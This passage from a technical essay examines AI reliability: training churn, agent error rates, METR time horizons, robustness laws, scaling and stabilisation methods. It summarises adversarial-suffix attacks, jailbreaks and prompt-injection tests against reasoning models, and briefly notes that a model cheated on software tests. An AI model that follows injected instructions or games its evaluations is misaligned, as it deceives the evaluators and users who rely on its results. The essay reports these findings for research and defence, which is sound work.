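For a bus on a city street, both kinds of evidence are +4, so the lead is 4 whatever the value of a. Training therefore doesn't favour any one value, and the resulting networks perform the same on an ordinary test. For a bus on a motorway, the evidence from shape is +4 but the evidence from the road is −4. A network with a = 0.8 then has a lead of 2.4 for "bus", while one with a = 0.2 has a lead of 2.4 for "lorry".

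One of the two networks is confidently wrong about a case that its test didn't cover. But neither network is especially sensitive to its input, since changing each kind of evidence by 0.01 changes the lead by at most 0.01. Rare cases can therefore produce the kind of failure described in the third step of the argument without the input sensitivity described in the second step.

### Errors in long tasks

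A language-model agent carries out a task by taking many actions in a row, such as searching the web, editing a file and running a program. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time and one error ruins the task, an agent completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the probability is about 90%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

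Independence can fail in several ways. An agent that is 99% reliable per step, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, is in effect 99.9% reliable per step. An unnoticed error may make later steps less reliable, because they build on it. Tasks can also vary in difficulty. Suppose the agent is 99.9% reliable per step on half of the tasks and 98.1% reliable on the other half. The average is still 99%, but the agent now completes about 53% of 100-step tasks, because it finishes 90% of the easier ones and 15% of the harder ones.

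Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the reliability of agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, which require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. They also used 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave each agent five paraphrases of every task, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data it received.

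They calculated 12 measures in four groups: consistency between attempts, robustness to changes, predictability and safety. The measure of consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so an agent's score falls if it starts to succeed sometimes at a task it used to fail every time.

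Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, even though accuracy rose considerably. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, meaning that agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt. Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but the effect of paraphrasing differed widely between models.

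The paraphrase measure could miss much input sensitivity, because it divides accuracy on the paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals. An agent that solved 60 of 100 original tasks and a different set of 60 after rewording would get a perfect score, although as many as 80 outcomes could have changed.

Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent how confident it was after each task. Recent models' confidence matched their overall success rate noticeably better than older models' did, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports can't help users decide which results to check.

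All five attempts used the same trained model, so these results don't measure sensitivity to training. The researchers minimized random word selection where they could, so the variation there probably came from rounding and similar hardware effects. For reasoning models they had to use the providers' default settings, so random selection may have contributed.

### The gap between 50% and 80% success

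METR measures how an agent's success declines as tasks get longer. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

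The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in early 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The writer Naam puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

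Measurements of time horizons this long are very uncertain. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the runs in which the model cheated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives new measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the test now includes much longer and more open-ended tasks.

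The 50% and 80% horizons would differ even if agents made independent errors at a constant rate. If h is the 50% horizon, success on a task of length t would be 0.5^(t/h), which is 80% when t is about 0.32h. Claude Opus 4.5 would then have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27. The measured gap is probably wider because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty for the agent.

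OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the company's own research tasks. It estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, reducing it to about 21%. The type of work mattered more than this difference in length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

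None of this is evidence of input sensitivity. An agent could always solve the same 80% of half-hour tasks and the same half of five-hour tasks, and always fail the rest. It would have an 80% horizon of half an hour and a 50% horizon of five hours, even if rewording a task never changed its answer. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even the mixed results reflect variation between attempts at an identical task. To measure input sensitivity, METR would have to compare success on pairs of almost identical tasks.

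Many jobs also require a success rate above 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that very few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake. Performance on messier work can be much worse. Naam estimates 80% horizons of about nine minutes for real tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

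### Four kinds of unpredictability

People call a network unpredictable when retraining changes its answers, when it answers the same question differently on different occasions, when a trivial change to the question changes the answer, or when it makes an error that nobody foresaw. The flip model can represent all four. Write the lead of the correct answer as

lead = m + a + b + c

Here a varies between training runs, b between repeated answers, and c between nearly identical inputs. If m is positive, errors come from unlucky values of the other terms. If m is well below zero, the error is systematic, and nearly every run gets the case wrong however the question is worded.

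| Kind of unpredictability | How to detect it | Could non-contractive training explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between training runs | Train again and ask the same question | Yes |
| Variation between repeated answers | Ask the same network the same question again | No, because the parameters stay the same |
| Variation between nearly identical inputs | Ask the same network slightly different versions, several times each | Only the part that is specific to one run |
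| Unforeseen systematic errors | Test several runs on new kinds of cases with known answers | No, if all the runs make the same error |

Churn can occur even when training is contractive. A contractive procedure still moves the decision boundary slightly when the training data change, which changes the prediction for any case between the old and new boundaries. Churn between fully trained runs that differ only in their starting weights is better evidence of a lack of contraction, because contractive training would have removed that difference.

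The BoolQ results roughly indicate how much of the error varies between runs. If all the disagreement came from questions with a mean lead of zero, those questions would account for about 5 of the 15 percentage points of error in each run. The other 10 points would be errors that every run makes. This split depends on the assumption of a zero mean lead, and it captures only the variation from fine-tuning. All five runs started from the same pretrained model, so an error caused by chance in pretraining could appear in every run and be counted as systematic.

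Retraining could also show which kind of failure led a network to call the overturned school bus a snowplough. If ten new networks trained with different seeds all answered "snowplough", the cause would probably be something they shared, such as too few training photographs of overturned vehicles. If half of them answered "bus", random differences in training would be a better explanation. The first network and its test score would not be enough to distinguish these cases.

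Some systematic failures are easy to foresee. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the agent reliability measures, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

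## Scale as a remedy

More data is an obvious remedy for failures on rare cases such as the overturned school bus. There is also a mathematical reason to want larger networks: a network with too few parameters can't fit noisy data smoothly.

### The law of robustness

Fitting n training examples usually takes about n parameters, since each example is an equation and each parameter an unknown. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of input dimensions. If a network with p parameters fits noisy data more closely than the noise should allow, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

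Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

With a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, the right side is about 32 for a million parameters and 1 for a billion. The theorem scales the inputs so that a typical one has a length of about 1. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, its input must move a distance of at least 2 to change the output from −1 to 1, while a constant of 32 allows the same change over a distance of about 0.06.

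The law depends on these assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one source, and their labels contain noise, which nobody could predict from the inputs. Without noise, a small, smooth network might fit the data perfectly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with gentle slopes has nearly the same value at almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
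- The output changes smoothly with the parameters, and the parameters aren't astronomically large. Otherwise a few parameters could store a whole dataset in their digits.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are randomly 1 or −1, and take a single function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, the function can't be near 1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, so one of the two values must be rare, with a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). To fit the labels, the function must take the rare value on about half of the n examples, which has a probability of about e^(−nd/L²) if we ignore constants. A network with p parameters can compute roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

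Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law can hardly be improved. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly always at least 1 apart, so placing a smooth bump of the right height on each example can fit any labels. This takes n(d + 1) parameters, and the bumps don't get steeper as n or d grows.

### What the law leaves open

Under the law, size is necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient. The bumps show that a smooth network of the right size exists, but gradient descent may not find it. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis in which random-feature models, which train only their last layer, stayed sensitive at every size. In the same analysis, some very wide networks became as smooth as the law permits once p reached about nd.

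The Lipschitz constant also describes only the steepest place in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data even though its average squared slope is extremely small, so the law doesn't imply that a typical photograph lies near a steep place. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for classifiers that is closer to what a user would want to know. As Peter summarises it, a classifier that fits all n examples has an average distance to its decision boundary of at most about p/(n√d), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers available to training. With the same million examples in 1,000 dimensions, the limit is about 0.03 when p is a million and about 1 when p is 32 million.

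Real photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. Peter proves that the law also holds under several weaker assumptions, including some kinds of dependence between examples. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition for inputs within a bounded region, but the bound weakens to about √(n/p). With a million parameters and a million examples, the guaranteed minimum steepness falls from 32 to 1. The number of extra parameters needed for a smooth fit therefore depends on how the inputs are distributed.

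Because n is in the numerator, adding data to a network of fixed size makes the bound worse if the network fits the noise in all of it. Engineers can avoid this by stopping training before the network fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which stopping early helped. A language model that sees each training passage only once has little chance to fit the noise, so the law may not constrain it.

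### More parameters

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an earlier experiment in which researchers trained networks on 60,000 handwritten digits to resist adversarial changes. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the digits vary in only 15 to 150 effective dimensions, the law requires about 1 to 10 million parameters. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs. The largest networks trained for robustness at the time had at most a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative because nobody knows the effective dimension or the noise level of such data.

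*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network with about a billion parameters, trained on roughly 5 billion examples, classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. It still classified 71% correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. That was over 10 percentage points better than earlier networks, but the result doesn't show whether ten times as many parameters would close the remaining gap.

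Size helps language models less reliably. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, to classify text. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers then used an automated attack that added a short string of tokens to each text to try to change the model's answer. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million, and on a task comparing word lengths, size made no clear difference.

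These tests measure worst-case sensitivity. *FLUKE* (2025) tested sensitivity to ordinary changes by giving three sizes of Llama 3.1 school mathematics problems edited in 11 ways, such as misspelling words or adding a negation.

| Type of edit | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Capital letters | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
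| Average of all 11 types | 10.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

Higher scores mean less robustness. Scaling up to 70 billion parameters gave most of the benefit, and the largest model did slightly worse on average than the middle one. Negation stayed difficult at every size, perhaps because it changes the correct answer, while a misspelling does not.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) divided words into unusual tokens without changing the text. On mathematics problems in several languages, this reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 21% and a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 16%. The two models scored almost the same on normally divided text, so the larger one was more robust without being better at the task. Here too, robustness improved most at the small end, between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

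### More data

Howe and colleagues review several studies which found that pretraining image classifiers on more unlabelled photographs improves their resistance to adversarial changes. More data may also reduce disagreement between training runs. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) finds that, in both image and language tasks, the uncertainty of a model's predictions follows regular trends as the training set grows. It suggests using these trends to estimate how much data a group of models needs before its predictions converge.

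Such trends describe average cases, and rare cases improve much more slowly. If one photograph in a million shows an overturned bus, a collection of 10 million contains about ten. Collecting 1,000 at random would take a billion photographs. An engineer who knew that overturned buses were a problem could look for 990 more, but this only works for failures that someone has foreseen.

### More computation in training

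Zaremba and colleagues write that more computation in ordinary pretraining has done little to improve adversarial robustness. They cite one comparison in which language models with more pretraining were, if anything, less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

Adversarial training uses the extra computation more effectively. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Larger models reached the same robustness in fewer rounds, but they used more computation in total because each round required more.

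The protection carried over only partly to other attacks. It worked against a weaker attack and, in the larger models, against text inserted at a slightly different position. No model reliably resisted text placed at the beginning of the prompt.

An attacker can also use more computation. Howe and colleagues found that, for a model of fixed size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training forced the attacker to use more as well, but less than twice as much, to keep the same success rate. If both sides kept doubling their computation, the attacker would gain. Larger models were harder to attack after the same amount of adversarial training computation, so the defender could eventually gain the advantage. This is an extrapolation from models with at most about 12 billion parameters.

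### More computation when answering

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested two of its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a passage that an attacker controlled. In another, they had to answer questions using a web page that contained misleading instructions. As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, even though the researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, whereas many other defences reduce it.

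The improvement was clearest when the rules were unambiguous. When it was unclear whether a request broke a safety policy, attackers could often find a wording that the policy didn't clearly cover. Longer reasoning didn't remove these loopholes, because the ambiguity was in the policy itself.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) show in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models also benefit from longer reasoning. However, they found that robustness consistently fell with longer reasoning when the attacker could access the intermediate steps. One reason may be that a longer text has more places where something can go wrong, even if the final answer is safe.

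*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that longer reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, and that model size doesn't explain the pattern. Its explanation is that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. If so, longer reasoning complements adversarial training but can't replace it.

### The cost of a power law

Even where scale helps, it may be an expensive way to remove errors. In many experiments, the error falls as a power of the resources N:

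error = A / N^α

Reducing the error by a factor of k then requires k^(1/α) times the resources.

| Exponent α | Resources needed to halve the error | Resources needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,150 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | about a million times | 10²⁰ times |

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, use this arithmetic to argue that scaling can't make language models reliable enough for science. They take their exponents from a 2020 OpenAI study of how language models' loss fell with scale, which found 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computation. They contrast these with Monte Carlo simulation, a method based on random sampling that scientists already consider slow, with an exponent of 0.5. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* also interprets the small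 exponents as a sign of poor returns.

The argument treats loss as error. A language model's loss measures how well it predicts the next token, and no model can predict every token, because many sentences have several good continuations. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that loss is not a true measure of error and that a slightly wrong prediction often does no harm.

Suppose the loss is 2 + N^(−1/3), where the 2 is unavoidable and N, the amount of resources, starts at 1. If N grows 1,000-fold, the avoidable part falls tenfold, from 1 to 0.1, but the total falls only from 3 to 2.1. The total can never fall tenfold, because it cannot go below 2. Someone who fitted a simple power law to the totals would get an exponent of about 0.05 and wrongly conclude that a tenfold improvement requires 10²⁰ times the resources.

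Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply to this criticism in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. They accept that separating out the unavoidable part of the loss can give an exponent near 1/3, but argue that this part dominates in large models, so the total loss still falls very slowly. They are right about the total loss, but an engineer who wants fewer mistakes cares about the avoidable part.

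Even with the corrected exponent, reducing the error takes a lot of computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so if both have to grow 1,000-fold, the computation grows a million-fold. Succi and colleagues also cite a theory that explains why exponents are small. Suppose a model approximates a smooth function by dividing a d-dimensional space into small cells and fitting a flat piece to each. Halving the width of the cells cuts the squared error sixteenfold but takes 2^d times as many cells, so the exponent is 4/d. That is 4,096 times as many cells in 12 dimensions, where the exponent is 1/3, and about a trillion times as many in 40 dimensions, where it is 0.1.

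Recent models have improved too fast to fit the pessimistic exponents. METR's 50% horizon rose about sevenfold in under a year, between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview. If agents make errors at a constant rate, the horizon is inversely proportional to that rate, so the error rate fell by the same factor. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so the true improvement may have been smaller. But at an exponent of 0.1, even a fourfold reduction in errors would take about a million times the resources, and no company can have increased its resources that much in a year.

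Much of the improvement probably came from changes that the 2020 exponents don't describe, such as training models to reason and use tools. Coveney and Succi explicitly exclude reasoning models from their analysis, though they doubt that systems built on language models can escape the same limits. Their argument is stronger against enlarging the same kind of model with the same training than against progress in general. Capability and reliability can still improve at different rates, as in the agent tests where consistency improved much less than accuracy.

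Scale can't fix some errors because the prompt lacks the information needed to avoid them. If a user asks for a good restaurant in Cambridge, using a larger model doesn't settle whether the user means the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a ceiling on reliability from this kind of uncertainty. More context, such as the country, can raise the ceiling, but some uncertainty may remain because people disagree about what counts as a good answer.

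### Bias and variance in repeated answers

The paper by Anthropic researchers that Kinne criticised asks what kind of errors remain as models improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Textbooks usually apply this split to networks from different training runs. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the network fixed and varied the random selection of tokens. On multiple-choice questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so those results include some input sensitivity.

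They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a model writes a program that passes a test with probability p, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 1 − p, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, the error is 0.9 and variance makes up 10% of it. At p = 0.9, the variance is the same, but the error is only 0.1, so variance makes up 90% of it.

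Over a set of such tests, error-incoherence equals the chance that the model would pass a test on a second attempt after failing it on the first. High incoherence therefore means that trying again would fix many of a model's failures, not that the model fails often.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about the model's own behaviour designed to reveal unsafe tendencies. When the researchers grouped questions by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took, incoherence rose with length in every setting.

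Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about equally accurate. A model may reason for longer on attempts where its reasoning has become confused, so long reasoning may be more a symptom of inconsistency than a cause. Consistent with this, when the researchers instructed models to reason more, incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4.

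Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. Variance also became a smaller share of the error on easy questions, but on the hardest ones its share stayed the same or grew, because variance fell more slowly than bias. This trend was noisy. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) finds that larger language models tend to be less uncertain in their answers. The two results are compatible, because variance can shrink while becoming a larger share of an error that shrinks faster. For example, if the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the variance from 0.1 to 0.08, the share rises from 25% to 40%.

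An artificial task showed the same pattern more clearly. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then had to continue from its own previous steps. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so the larger networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a long path consistently. (A survey in the paper also found that people judged more intelligent AI models, animals and organisations to be less coherent, but this measures opinions.)

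Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this only for tasks like the ones they studied, which had clear targets. They acknowledge that badly specified training objectives could make bias dominate instead. The models are also from 2025, and the size comparison covers one model family.

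Kinne objects that the method measures consistency against benchmark answers, while organisations need to know whether a model's output matches reality. She worries most about "epistemic drift", her term for a model staying consistent and passing its usual tests while its answers gradually move away from the truth. Where the correct answers are known, the method could detect this drift as bias. Her objection is stronger where nobody has the correct answers or a benchmark is out of date.

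Hägele and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They explain that bias has no meaning without a target, so they chose multiple-choice questions and programs with automatic tests. For open-ended safety questions, they measured only how much the answers varied. But this defends their measurements more than their prediction about industrial accidents, because many real tasks have no agreed target.

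### What voting can repair

If a model's answers vary, one can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. The table shows how often a majority vote is right on a question with two possible answers, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Chance that one answer is right | Vote of 3 | Vote of 11 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
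| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Voting makes a model's answers more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only when the right answer is already the model's most likely one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, voting will almost always select it, even where the model would sometimes have been right without voting.

Hägele and colleagues tested a related method, averaging the probabilities that o4-mini gave to the possible answers to difficult science questions. They collected 320 responses to each question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias didn't change. For example, an error of 0.4 that consists of 0.25 squared bias and 0.15 variance would fall to 0.265 with ten responses, and no number of responses could bring it below 0.25.

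Averaging reduces only the variance part of the error, but it does so efficiently. Cutting the variance tenfold takes ten times the computation, while the same cut in an error that falls with an exponent of 0.3 takes about 2,150 times.

Repeating the question averages out only the variation in answers to the same input. Rewording it for each attempt would also average out some of the variation in answers to nearly identical inputs. Neither removes errors specific to the network's training run or errors common to all training runs.

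Asking several different models can reduce the errors that are specific to one training run, but models often make the same mistakes. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of larger models have become more alike. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.3, averaging any number of models removes at most 70% of the variance. Voting can't correct a mistake that all the models make, such as calling the overturned bus a snowplough.

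Voting also requires every attempt to start from the same situation. An agent can compare ten drafts of an email before sending one, but once it has sent the wrong email or deleted the wrong file, it usually can't go back and try again.

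## Stability as a remedy

Voting can't undo an email that an agent has already sent, so a network that is stable in the first place would be better. Some methods make training less sensitive, so that small differences in data, starting weights or arithmetic lead to more similar networks. Others limit how much a trained network's output can change when its input changes. Most of these methods reduce accuracy, require more computation, or both.

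### Weight decay

Weight decay, a penalty of strength α on large weights, adds α to the curvature of the loss in every direction. Gradient flow then contracts everywhere in Euclidean distance if α is larger than the magnitude of the original loss's most negative curvature.

The most negative curvature in the double well is −1. A penalty with α = 0.5 leaves two minima but moves them from ±1 to about ±0.71. With α = 1.1, the curvature is at least 0.1 everywhere and every run converges to 0. But 0 is a local maximum of the original loss, so the penalty makes training contractive by removing both solutions that fit the data.

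A weak penalty can still bring runs together in a flat valley. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the runs from (2, 0) and (1, 0) ended 0.84 apart without a penalty. With α = 0.1, both reach about (0.95, 0.95), but the network then computes 0.9x instead of x.

In practice the penalty is often much smaller. With α = 0.0001 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, a gap in a flat direction shrinks by only about 22% over 25,000 steps. Weight decay may even reduce stability, although Kwok and colleagues report conflicting results. They speculate that any reduction comes from its effect on the sharpness of the loss.

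This could happen through normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network to a standard range. If such a layer follows a set of weights, halving all those weights leaves the output unchanged. But a step of a given length is then twice as large relative to the weights, so the gradient doubles and the curvature quadruples. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so it could push the sharpness towards the limit of 2/η even though it directly adds only 0.0001 to the curvature.

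Kwok and colleagues also found that Adam, a training method that rescales each parameter's step, reduced stability. Engineers usually train large language models with a version of Adam, along with weight decay and warm-up.

### Smaller steps, larger batches and flatter minima

Warm-up is the gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, extending it from 2% to 20% of training reduced the early instability but didn't remove it. A small learning rate prevents overshooting where the curvature is high, but it doesn't help where the curvature is negative. In the double well, a smaller learning rate only makes runs on opposite sides of the hump take longer to reach their separate minima.

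Larger batches reduce the randomness of each step. Using four times as many examples halves the typical error in the gradient but takes four times the computation per step. This should help most when two runs receive different batches. Kwok and colleagues' conflicting results on batch size don't test this, because both copies received the same batches.

Permanently using a smaller learning rate and larger batches might make training steadier but leave the finished network more sensitive to its input. Ma and Ying found smoother networks at larger learning rates and smaller batches. Warm-up carries less of this risk because the learning rate later rises to its usual value.

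Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) instead steers training toward flat regions of the loss. At each step it moves the parameters a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. In a bowl with curvature h, this adds hρ to the length of the gradient. With ρ = 0.05, the addition is 1 in a steep bowl with h = 20 and 0.05 in a shallow one with h = 1, which makes it harder for training to settle in the steep one. SAM needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. In experiments by Crawford and colleagues, SAM removed many weaknesses specific to one network but left the shared fragile features in place.

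### Combining networks

An ensemble trains several networks and averages their outputs. Suppose that, for a given input, the usual answer's lead varies between training runs with a standard deviation equal to its mean. Two single networks then disagree on that input 27% of the time. Averaging nine independent runs cuts the standard deviation to a third, and two such ensembles disagree only 0.27% of the time. If the mean lead is zero, the ensemble's choice is still random. An ensemble of nine also takes nine times the computation to train and to run.

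Contraction would remove the divergence between networks that ensembles benefit from. When Kwok and colleagues combined an original ResNet-20 with a disturbed copy, the ensemble was more accurate when the two networks represented images more differently. This pattern didn't hold for the vision transformers they fine-tuned.

Averaging the weights instead of the outputs leaves only one network to run. Averaging works when the networks share a low-loss region. For example, two runs of the two-weight network ended at (2.06, 0.49) and (1.27, 0.79), and the product of their averaged weights is about 1.07, close to the correct 1. Averaging fails in the double well, where the average of +1 and −1 is 0, the top of the hump. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model often share a region, so people merge language models this way. But Kwok and colleagues found little or no relation between the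 distance separating two fine-tuned language models and the loss barrier between them, so an engineer has to measure the barrier to know whether averaging will work.

Distillation can reduce churn between an old model and its replacement. The engineer trains the new network partly on the correct answers and partly on the old network's outputs. If training on the new data alone would give an output of 1.2 on some case where the old network gives 1.0, weighting the two squared errors equally leads to 1.1, which halves the change. Training also moves the new network toward the old one's mistakes, so too much weight on the old outputs preserves errors that retraining could have fixed.

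### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a strict form of stability, designed to keep a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible outcomes,

probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other + δ

The engineer chooses the small numbers ε and δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a change to one record can raise a 50% chance of the answer "bus" to at most 55.3%. The usual method limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of these gradients.

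Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, which is only one source of training sensitivity. Because private training adds noise, two runs on identical data can still disagree. For example, a procedure that ignores its data and labels each photograph by coin toss is perfectly private, yet any two runs disagree on about half of the photographs.

Private training can reduce accuracy substantially. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) cites a 2017 comparison in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Errors more than doubled in both cases.

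### Lipschitz layers

An engineer can limit input sensitivity by keeping the norm of every layer at or below 1, for example by dividing each weight matrix by its norm. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is then at most 1. The gap between two output scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the input, so if the top score leads every other by 0.2, no input change shorter than 0.2/√2, or about 0.141, can alter the answer. This is roughly 36/255, a standard distance in tests of such networks.

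Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test photographs that the network classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change within a given distance would alter the classification. This approach has long performed poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales it up to networks with billions of parameters and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet over earlier work by 8% at distance 1 and by 3% at distance 36/255. The two results come from separate networks, each tuned for its distance.

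A distance of 1 is small for an image. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. A change of length 1 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.0026, less than the usual brightness step of 1/255. An attack that changes every value by 4/255 produces a change of length about 6.

A Lipschitz network's output can't change quickly as its input changes, so the network must trade accuracy against the size of the correct class's lead over the others. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) controls this trade-off by multiplying the scores by a number, the temperature, before computing the loss. With two classes and a temperature of 100, a lead of 0.05 brings the usual classification loss down to 0.007, so training can focus on photographs that the network still gets wrong. At a temperature of 1, the same lead gives a loss of 0.67,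 so training keeps enlarging it. Raising the temperature therefore tends to improve accuracy but reduce the guaranteed distances.

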